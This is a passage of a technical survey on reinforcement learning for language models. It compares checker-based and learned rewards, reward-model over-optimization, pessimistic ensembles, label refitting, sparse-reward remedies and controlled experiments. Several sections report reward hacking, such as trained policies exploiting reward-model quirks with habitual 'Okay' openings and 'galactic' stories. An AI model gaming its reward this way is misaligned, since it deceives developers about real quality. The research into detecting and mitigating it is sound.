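$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where R is the reward range and C measures how well the reference policy covers the target. The left-hand term shrinks as N grows, because good responses are more likely to be in the sample. The right-hand term grows because large errors are too, and a matching lower bound shows that this harm is real in the worst case.

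Their own method draws N responses, estimates λ from them and then samples according to the factor above. Its shortfall is guaranteed to be at most about √(Cε²), which is the best guarantee any method can achieve in general, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On school-level mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate once N was large enough, but this method did not. However, it needs somewhat more samples to reach its best guarantee, and the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

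### Caution from disagreement

*AERO* uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose pairs for labelling, but this disagreement can also make training more cautious. A method is pessimistic if it gives a response a low estimated reward when the evidence is uncertain. The simplest pessimistic method for an ensemble uses the lowest of the models' scores, so a response that one model overrates gets a high reward only if all the others also score it highly.

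*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* extends the idea to DPO with a method called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each, using a slightly cautious DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, with a correction for each prompt and a rescaling of the total. Suppose three policies write a good response 50%, 60% and 40% of the time, and an overrated one 30%, 1% and 2% of the time. The minimums are 40% and 1%, so the combined policy writes the good response 40 times as often as the overrated one, compared with about 4.5 times as often if the probabilities were averaged.

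DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, but Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data don't cover other responses. Earlier cautious versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowing the policy that wrote the stored responses, or one close to it, which is impossible when the responses come from another company's model. The new proof treats every prompt and response as a separate item, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Taken literally, that requirement is impractical for text.

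In experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level where DPO's fell. At its best point, PEPO beat the starting Llama model 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier cautious methods. Two or three subsets were enough, and with the 7-billion-parameter models more subsets made the results worse because each policy had less data. Barla and colleagues acknowledge that generating text takes longer, because it requires every member of the ensemble, and that the method doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further.

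*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns past errors into a range of plausible values, and trains the policy for the worst case within that range. Its guarantee assumes that the preference model is correct and the data are exchangeable, meaning roughly that new comparisons come from the same source as the old ones.

A larger reward model would also help, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that reward models start from extensively pretrained language models, so a bigger one isn't always affordable. None of these methods adds information about the true reward. They can stop a policy from optimizing for unsupported scores, but they also lead it to pass over some good responses for which the evidence is weak.

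### Refitting the reward model on fresh labels

Fresh labels do add information. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k rounds and refits the reward model before each, and if α and β stay the same, the gold score becomes

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

This is the original curve stretched by a factor of k in both directions. Ten rounds would give a peak ten times as high, at ten times the distance. The peak can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough.

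*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how over-optimization changed over four rounds of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main proxy reward models had 70 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy learned from the labels. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained with every method.

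Training each proxy on all the labels so far worked best. By the end, that proxy had four times as much data, so its advantage might come from quantity alone. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first-round proxy, which also had 1,000 pairs. That improvement must come from using pairs of responses that the trained policy was generating.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original policy, discarding the earlier policy training, and trained it against the improved proxy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from over-optimization in an earlier round, because its output had become too uniform for further training to change much. Averaging the scores of the successive proxies was no better than using the newest one. Taking the lowest score helped more when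 the proxies were larger.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show that the problem persists in recent models. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences, and separately trained it as a story writer. The reward model's score rose throughout, but the counsellor's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writer's peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

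They then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding to the original 30,000 pairs about 15,000 more that targeted the bad habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the new policy over-optimized again, mostly through different habits. This is only limited evidence against fresh labels, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. The researchers marked a response as better if it showed none of the listed habits and the old reward model scored it highly, so the new labels repeated many of the old model's mistakes.

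*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step using the policy's own responses, without outside labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a reward model and a policy adapt to each other without an external check, both can settle on the same shortcut.

### The lag that remains

Fresh labels can correct errors on responses that the policy already writes often, but they do little about an error it has yet to exploit. In the earlier example, 1,000 new pairs from the reference policy contain 2,000 responses, and there is a 14% chance that none of them includes the trick. Even if two do, a network may not learn much from them. Training with β at 1 then brings the trick to 89% of the output. The next batch of labels will almost certainly include the trick, but by then the policy has spent a whole round learning it, a delay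 that doesn't occur when training on the true reward. The refitted reward model may also have a different flaw.

Shorter rounds reduce this lag at the cost of more frequent labelling. They don't remove errors that annotators share.

Baldo and colleagues shortened the delay in another way. Every five training steps, a second language model checked a sample of the policy's responses for habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and wrote a penalty for one of them. A third model applied the penalties to every response. With the penalties, the counsellor's benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the writer's peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, but the advantage persisted with a different judge. The penalties add outside judgement, though from a language model rather than psychologists, and they also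 come late. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties, until a penalty that explicitly covered the habit took effect.

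## When the true reward is slow to learn from

A policy trained on the true reward can't over-optimize it, because the score that rises during training is the one that matters. But the policy may still learn very slowly. For example, a checker may correctly fail every attempt at a hard problem, but these identical scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

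Suppose a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the policy passes a certain prompt with probability p. Without a KL penalty, the objective for that prompt is p itself, and its gradient is the average of r∇log π over the policy's responses. The average of ∇log π without the reward is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. Combining these two facts gives

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\big(g_{\text{pass}}-g_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

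where g_pass and g_fail are the averages of ∇log π over passing and failing responses. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 when the policy passes half the time and 0.001 when it passes once in 1,000 attempts.

In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a group of G attempts at the same prompt. GRPO and similar methods weight each attempt by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If k attempts pass, the estimate is

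$$\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\big(\hat g_{\text{pass}}-\hat g_{\text{fail}}\big)$$

where the hats mark averages over the group. If all the attempts fail, or all pass, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. This is about Gp when p is small. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and groups of 16, the chance is 1.6%, so the policy has to write about 63 groups, or 1,000 responses, for each group that affects training. At a success rate of one half, practically every group affects training.

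Failures carry some information, but subtracting the group average discards it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) measures each attempt against a fixed reference instead, so every failure lowers the probability of that response. On school-level mathematics with groups of four, this raised accuracy to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a standard method that subtracts the average. With groups of eight, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%. The change can't do much when successes are very rare. Since the gradients of all responses average to zero, pushing away from the average failure moves the policy towards success only p/(1 − p) times as strongly as pushing towards the average success, or 1/999 as strongly in the example. Consistent with this, the gains were largest for moderately weak models above a minimum level of ability.

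*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows how much a model's initial success rate matters. With a pass/fail reward, a video model's success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% in 1,000 steps. On another puzzle, FlowFree, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. Several changes made training stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.

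### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, but scores that are nearly equal cause a similar problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the score over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its expected true reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

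$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where r̂ is the reward used for training, whether learned or true. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't then grow quickly either. Dividing the variance by a million makes this minimum time 100 times longer.

A perfectly accurate reward model can still give rewards with low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a reward model ranks every response correctly, gives the best one a score of 1 and gives all the others scores within 0.0001 of zero. The reward variance is 0.09 for a policy that writes the best response 10% of the time, but about 0.000001 for a policy that writes it once in a million attempts. This makes the reward model a good choice for the first policy but nearly useless for the second.

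Two further theorems make this precise for policies with one adjustable number per response. The first is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can be much faster. The inaccurate model gives one good response a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still learns the good response in a time inversely proportional to that response's starting probability. The second theorem is that the faster of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, which ignores how far apart the scores are, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

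Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise in a gradient estimated from a few samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling didn't change their results. Scaling also can't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the scores all remain zero.

### A learned reward that was ahead at first

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a gold reward model and a Pythia policy of 2.8 billion parameters. They used about 33,000 relabelled comparisons to train reward models and kept about 8,300 other prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of stored responses and the policy's own responses. A sixth was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking but almost removed the score differences on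 those prompts. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policy.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |
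| Gold | 0.256 | 100% |

Progress was much slower with the shrunken gold reward than with less accurate rewards. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward did. With longer training, the runs on learned rewards levelled off sooner, and their gold scores could fall.

The common scale helps to explain the early lead. It gave each reward a total variance of about 1 across all prompts and responses, but a policy can use only the variance between responses to the same prompt, because it doesn't choose its prompts. That share was only about a quarter for the gold reward and nearly two thirds for the reward model in the top row. Part of the lead could therefore come from larger effective updates, although changing the learning rate had no noticeable effect on the trends.

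Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, while accuracy, averaged over both kinds of response, correlated at −0.40. But in three repetitions with other policies or another gold model, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. Variance was better at predicting how fast the training reward rose than how fast the gold reward did.

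A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. One 8-billion-parameter reward model produced the largest gold gain for a fine-tuned Llama policy (0.320) and the smallest for an instruction-tuned Llama policy of the same size (0.097). Another had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and never produced the largest gold gain.

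### When a fairly good response delays the best one

High reward variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. If a policy has one adjustable number per response, that number grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. The number can therefore grow faster for a common response that is fairly good than for a rare one that is better.

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad ones, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, and that of the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the best response becomes rarer at first. The policy moves to the mediocre response, where the reward variance is low, and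 takes a long time to leave it.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this delay can be arbitrarily long. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a low score removes the delay, so an error in the reward can speed up learning. If the best response starts with probability q, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13) time, while training with the error takes at most on the order of 1/q. The difference grows without limit as q shrinks, but the guaranteed ratio grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only about 3 when q is one in a million.

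The proof covers a single prompt and exact gradients. To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues designed a measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores mistakes that are harmless according to their theory. Across 13 reward models, this measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

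### Credit for part of the work

When every attempt fails, a developer can use a denser signal that distinguishes between failures. The simplest is partial credit, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. Partial credit needs no reward model because the checker still computes the score.

Partial credit can delay learning by rewarding half-finished responses. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy trained with half points sometimes learned only that one, while a policy trained with the stricter reward could learn both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both versions tended to work. There were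 also exceptions where only partial credit worked.

*CoRPO* (2025) identifies another risk, in subtracting the group average from each score. If 15 attempts score −1 and one scores −0.5, the average is −0.97 and the last attempt has a positive advantage. Training then makes that attempt more likely, although it failed. More generally, *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that giving rewards more often can lower the success rate.

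A developer can also score each step of a solution. One way is to have the model finish the solution several times from before the step and several times from after it, and score the step by the change in the success rate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this method on a search problem. The model saw a list of the connections in a network with ten branches of ten points each, and had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the path, even in the continuations, so every step scored zero.

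Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models write the continuations. These models solved 65% and 85% of the problems, and at least half of the step scores were no longer zero. The policy still learned nothing useful and often filled its responses with repeated words. They suspect that a step is useful only to a policy that can continue from it, and that the stronger models were too different from the model being trained.

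A network trained to score steps would give a signal even when no continuation succeeds. But its scores can be wrong, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that using those scores in place of the checker leads to over-optimization.

### The likelihood of a known answer

If the data contain a reference answer, the policy's own probabilities can provide a denser signal. The policy writes its reasoning z, and the reward is the log-probability it then assigns to the reference answer a*:

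$$R(z)=\log\pi(a^*\,|\,x,z)$$

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with several alternatives, including the probability without the logarithm. This probability equals the average pass/fail reward over all the answers the policy might give after the same reasoning, so using it removes the randomness from sampling a single answer. But the probability is still tiny when success is rare. If better reasoning raises the probability of the reference answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the probability reward barely changes, while the log-probability rises by 6.9.

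The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, the log-probability reward did about as well as pass/fail training or better. For Llama on the larger set, its success rate was 32.4%, against 28.6% for pass/fail training. When the models sampled their answers at random, the log-probability reward did much worse, with 18.0% against 28.5%. The log-probability reward heavily penalises a policy for giving the reference answer almost no probability, so the policy learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers.

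The reward also works for long answers that no program can check, but on mathematical proofs it shrank Llama's reasoning from 474 tokens to 9. The resulting model predicted the reference proofs about as well as a model trained to imitate them without reasoning. The probability reward led to no improvement, because the probability of an entire proof is practically zero.

This method rewards new reasoning for making the stored answer more likely under the policy's own probabilities. The stored answer is the outside evidence, so no one labels the reasoning. This is close to using an answer key when answers are short and have one correct form. With a proof, however, the method rewards reasoning that makes the stored text more likely, even if the policy would have written a different proof that is just as good.

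### Easier problems first

Adding easier problems keeps the true reward and changes only the prompts. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed their ten-branch problems with an equal number that had five branches of five points each. With only pass/fail rewards, the model learned to solve the hard problems too.

The choice of easier problems matters. When the easier problems had only two branches, the model learned to try two and then guess, which fails on problems with ten. When their branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections without searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Mixing all the difficulties worked, so a developer with a wide enough variety of problems doesn't need to know in advance which ones will help. The method still needs some problems that the starting model can solve.

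### Learning faster and ending higher

The claim that denser or learned rewards speed up early training is easily confused with the claim that they improve the best attainable result. By definition, no policy has a higher expected true reward than the one that maximises it. Training on another signal can therefore produce a better final policy only if training on the true reward gets stuck or runs out of computing power before reaching that maximum.

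Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate speed from the final level by fitting a curve to the pass rate R after an amount of computing C:

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and B and C_mid describe how quickly training approaches it. In experiments on mathematics that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, changing how problems were selected or how advantages were scaled mostly affected speed. Some methods that were ahead early in training had lower ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same pass/fail reward, so a plateau is not always caused by the reward.

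A denser reward sometimes speeds up training without improving the final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a sample to a target orientation. Rewarding movements in the right direction made training faster, but an agent rewarded only for reaching the target did equally well by the end.

The best evidence for a higher final level comes from tasks where the starting model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that are solved in a programming language invented for the study, which sorts robots by coloured patterns, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed raised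 that fraction for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

Switching to the full-pass reward at that point changed the outcome. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes over those 450 steps. Partial credit made the first successes possible, and training on the true reward then raised the success rate.

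This result bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that it couldn't already solve in many attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Averaged over five models, ordinary training with a checker lowered this share by 0.5 percentage points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions and then continued with pass/fail rewards. The teacher's solutions contain information that pass/fail rewards lack, so the gain isn't due to the order of the problems alone. Prakash and Buvanesh used no teacher, so a teacher's solutions can't explain their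 result, but it comes from a single artificial task.

None of these higher final levels came from a learned reward. A reward model can give 16 failed attempts 16 different scores, but if its training data contained no success on such a problem, favouring the higher-scoring failures may not lead towards a success. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, training with learned rewards improved faster at first than training with the gold reward, but levelled off sooner. The main evidence that a learned reward can also produce a better final result than the true reward comes from simulated robotics, where it sometimes did.

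## Training runs that compared the two kinds of reward

A fair comparison of true and learned rewards would change only the source of the reward, but few experiments do this. Many also change how fresh the labels are or which update rule trains the policy, and some use a reward model already trained on a large amount of outside data.

### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight robot-control tasks and seven Atari games. Some agents received the true reward at every step, while others received only a reward learned from preferences. To produce the learned reward, a judge watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A network learned to predict these choices, and its output became the reward. The judge was either a person or a program that always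 picked the clip with the higher true reward.

All the robots used one learning algorithm and all the game-playing agents used another, with nearly the same settings for both kinds of reward. The judges compared new clips throughout training, which kept the labels up to date, but the labels covered less than 1% of what the agents did.

The robots nearly matched those trained on the true reward after 700 comparisons from the program, and did slightly better after 1,400. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave points for behaviour that usually came before a high reward, so the agent got credit sooner. Whether or not that is the reason, the agents trained on the true reward had not reached the best possible policy.

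The program made no mistakes, and error-free comparisons of whole responses reveal only their order. Comparisons of clips can reveal more, because a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. If a clip with one large gain beats a clip with two small ones, the label provides information about the relative sizes of the gains.

On most robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On the Ant robot task, they worked much better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning.

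The games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from the program, agents matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong. They reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and agents trained on these usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number from the program, or slightly worse. The exception was the driving game Enduro, where an untrained agent rarely passes another car by chance. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent got closer to passing one, and agents trained on their choices beat those trained on the true reward. A different learning algorithm did about as well as the agents trained on people's choices while using the true reward, so better exploration could also solve the problem.

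Another experiment in the same study changed only the timing of the comparisons. The agents had the usual number, but the program made all of them at the start of training. These agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies. Making all the comparisons at the start therefore hurt performance more than replacing true rewards with comparisons made throughout training.

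In the other experiment, the network learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. Scores may be harder for a network to learn from than comparisons, even though they contain more information.

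In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) convert true rewards into comparisons. They use the rewards to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, mark the action with the higher estimate as preferred, and train on the pairs with a loss like DPO's. On six control tasks, this matched or beat soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the same rewards. Since both methods had the true reward, the result is about the update rule and doesn't show that preferences can replace rewards.

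### Code, and how many attempts to count

Results on mathematics and code depend partly on how many attempts the test allows. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@100 falls to 50%.

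*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares PPO with DPO on programming problems, using the same test suites to judge programs for both. In PPO training, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. For DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, which were sorted into winners and losers by their test results. When all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the winner. The table gives pass@5 on the introductory problems of the APPS benchmark.

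| Code Llama model | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat DPO at every model size but improved on the starting model only at the two larger sizes. PPO scored new programs from the current policy at every step, whereas DPO trained on programs sampled in advance, so either the update rule or the fresher data could explain the gap.

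The gap also depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO. Without normalised advantages, large batches and a gradually updated reference policy, PPO with the largest model solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than DPO. On a harder benchmark, CodeContests, PPO without these refinements raised pass@10 from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered pass@1,000 from 12.0% to 7.7%. With all three, it raised both, to 6.8% and 21.4%. Training on a true reward can therefore narrow or broaden the range of problems a policy can solve, depending on details of the training.

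### Freshness and update rule with the same checker

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained the Llama model from their chat experiments on mathematics, using a checker to judge the answers. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped any problem where the model's responses were all correct or all incorrect. Offline DPO also had true verdicts, but all its responses came from the starting model, so they became less and less like those of the policy it was training.

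Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 47.4% before training. It rose to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.7% with fully online DPO. Updating the policy that wrote the responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9%. GRPO, which uses the verdicts as rewards instead of forming pairs, reached 58.1%. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the three online or nearly online methods were indistinguishable. A larger test set gave the same pattern.

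These runs separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the update rule better than the code experiments do. With true verdicts throughout, switching from old responses to new ones added about 5 points, while replacing DPO with GRPO made no improvement. The separation isn't perfect, because some online runs updated the reference policy along with the sampling policy. On mathematics, keeping the reference fixed made the online runs more likely to collapse into very short responses.

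The update rule mattered a little more in chat, where a reward model scored the responses, but neither GRPO nor online DPO was consistently better. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate was 75.2% for GRPO and 83.1% for online DPO. On Arena-Hard, online DPO scored higher with one judge and GRPO scored higher with another.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites two studies in which a policy trained only to imitate its own correct responses, with new ones sampled as it improved, performed nearly as well as GRPO on checkable tasks. This agrees with the shuffling experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which an imitation loss was less sensitive to the order of the data than a contrastive loss.

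### Replacing the checker with a reward model

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, come closest to changing only the source of the reward. They trained two base models with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, with rewards from either a rule-based checker or a 7-billion-parameter reward model. For each base model, all the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and scored fresh responses from the current policy. One training set had answers that a program can easily check, and the other had answers in more flexible formats, for which the checker often marks correct responses as wrong. The table gives the average pass@1 on four benchmarks with easily checked answers.

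| Policy and training problems | Before | Reward model | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion, easy to check | 48.2% | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, hard to check | 48.2% | 55.1% | 47.4% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion, easy to check | 33.3% | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion, hard to check | 33.3% | 35.4% | 34.6% |

The checker and the reward model did about equally well as sources of reward on problems that suit the checker. On other problems, the reward model did better. Its lead was wide with Qwen3, where training with the checker left the policy slightly worse than before.

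The near-tie is surprising because in the chat experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, online training with the gold reward beat training with a learned reward by more than 20 points. The likely reason for the difference is that the two learned rewards were trained on very different data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues fitted theirs to the comparisons in the experiment, while Tao and colleagues used a mathematics reward model trained on other data. Such models are trained mostly on solutions whose correctness a program can establish, so much of what this one learned probably came from a checker. The experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that a good learned reward can replace a checker, but it can't show whether a reward model fitted to human preferences would do so.

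The checker had an advantage too, because it was given the reference answer to each training problem and the reward model was not. A similar rule-based checker also graded the four benchmarks, which may favour the policy trained with one. Some of the reported figures may be wrong, because the policy trained with the reward model has identical scores on all four benchmarks whether it was trained on hard-to-check problems or on a mixture of both kinds of problem. The study reports only pass@1, so it doesn't show which reward leaves the policy able to solve more problems over many attempts.

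A learned judge that is given the reference answer is a different kind of substitute for a true reward, because it only has to recognise a match. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared training the same 4-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker and with a general 120-billion-parameter language model that judged whether each answer was equivalent to the reference. When most training answers were simple numbers, the average test score was 28.7% with the rules and 30.5% with the judge. When the answers were objects such as equations and matrices, the scores were 16.3% and 31.8%.

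The same study trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with three sources of reward: an ordinary reward model, a rule-based checker and a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The judge gave the best results on both mathematics and chat. It had several advantages: it was larger than the reward model, it could reason, and the researchers had trained it on 18,774 of the starting policy's own responses, which a stronger model had labelled as correct or incorrect. Judges trained on another model's responses worked less well, which suggests that a learned reward benefits from training on labelled responses from the policy it will score.

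For code, a developer can replace running the tests with a faster check. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, changing only the reward between runs. None of the rewards was a preference model. One came from running each program on its tests, and another from static checking, which looks for faults in the code without running it. Static checking gave a higher average score across five benchmarks for three of the four models, though for one of them by only 0.1 points. It also cut training time by up to half. The researchers deliberately chose hard problems, on which most programs fail their tests. On such problems, models may learn more from a less accurate reward that gives different scores to different failing programs.

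### Separating the three effects

The table sorts the main comparisons by what changed. A positive difference favours the second option in the pair.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: 1,400 comparisons, then true reward (robots) | source, and amount of feedback | tasks, algorithm | slightly negative |
| Tao and colleagues: reward model, then checker (easy to check) | source | problems, starting model, freshness, update rule | +1.9 and −0.5 points |
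| Tao and colleagues: reward model, then checker (hard to check) | source | the same | −7.7 and −0.8 points |
| Ouyang and colleagues: static checking, then running tests | source | problems, starting model, freshness, update rule | +2.6, −0.1, −3.3 and −2.0 points |
| Christiano and colleagues: early labels, then labels throughout | freshness | source, number of labels, algorithm | positive |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: offline DPO, then online DPO | freshness, possibly the reference policy | source, problems, starting model, loss | +5.0 points |
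| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO, then GRPO | update rule | source, problems, starting model, freshness | −0.6 points |
| *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*: DPO, then PPO (34 billion) | freshness and update rule | source, problems, starting model | +10.2 points |

Freshness is the only factor whose effect goes in the same direction in every experiment that isolates it. The effect of the reward's source varies much more, because "learned reward" covers both a small network fitted to a few thousand comparisons and a specialised model with extensive outside training. None of the mathematics or code experiments compares a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human preferences with a checker on the same problems. Human preferences about mathematics may favour clear writing over correct answers, so such a comparison could show a larger gap between the two rewards than the experiments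 by Tao and colleagues did.

### Using both rewards for one response

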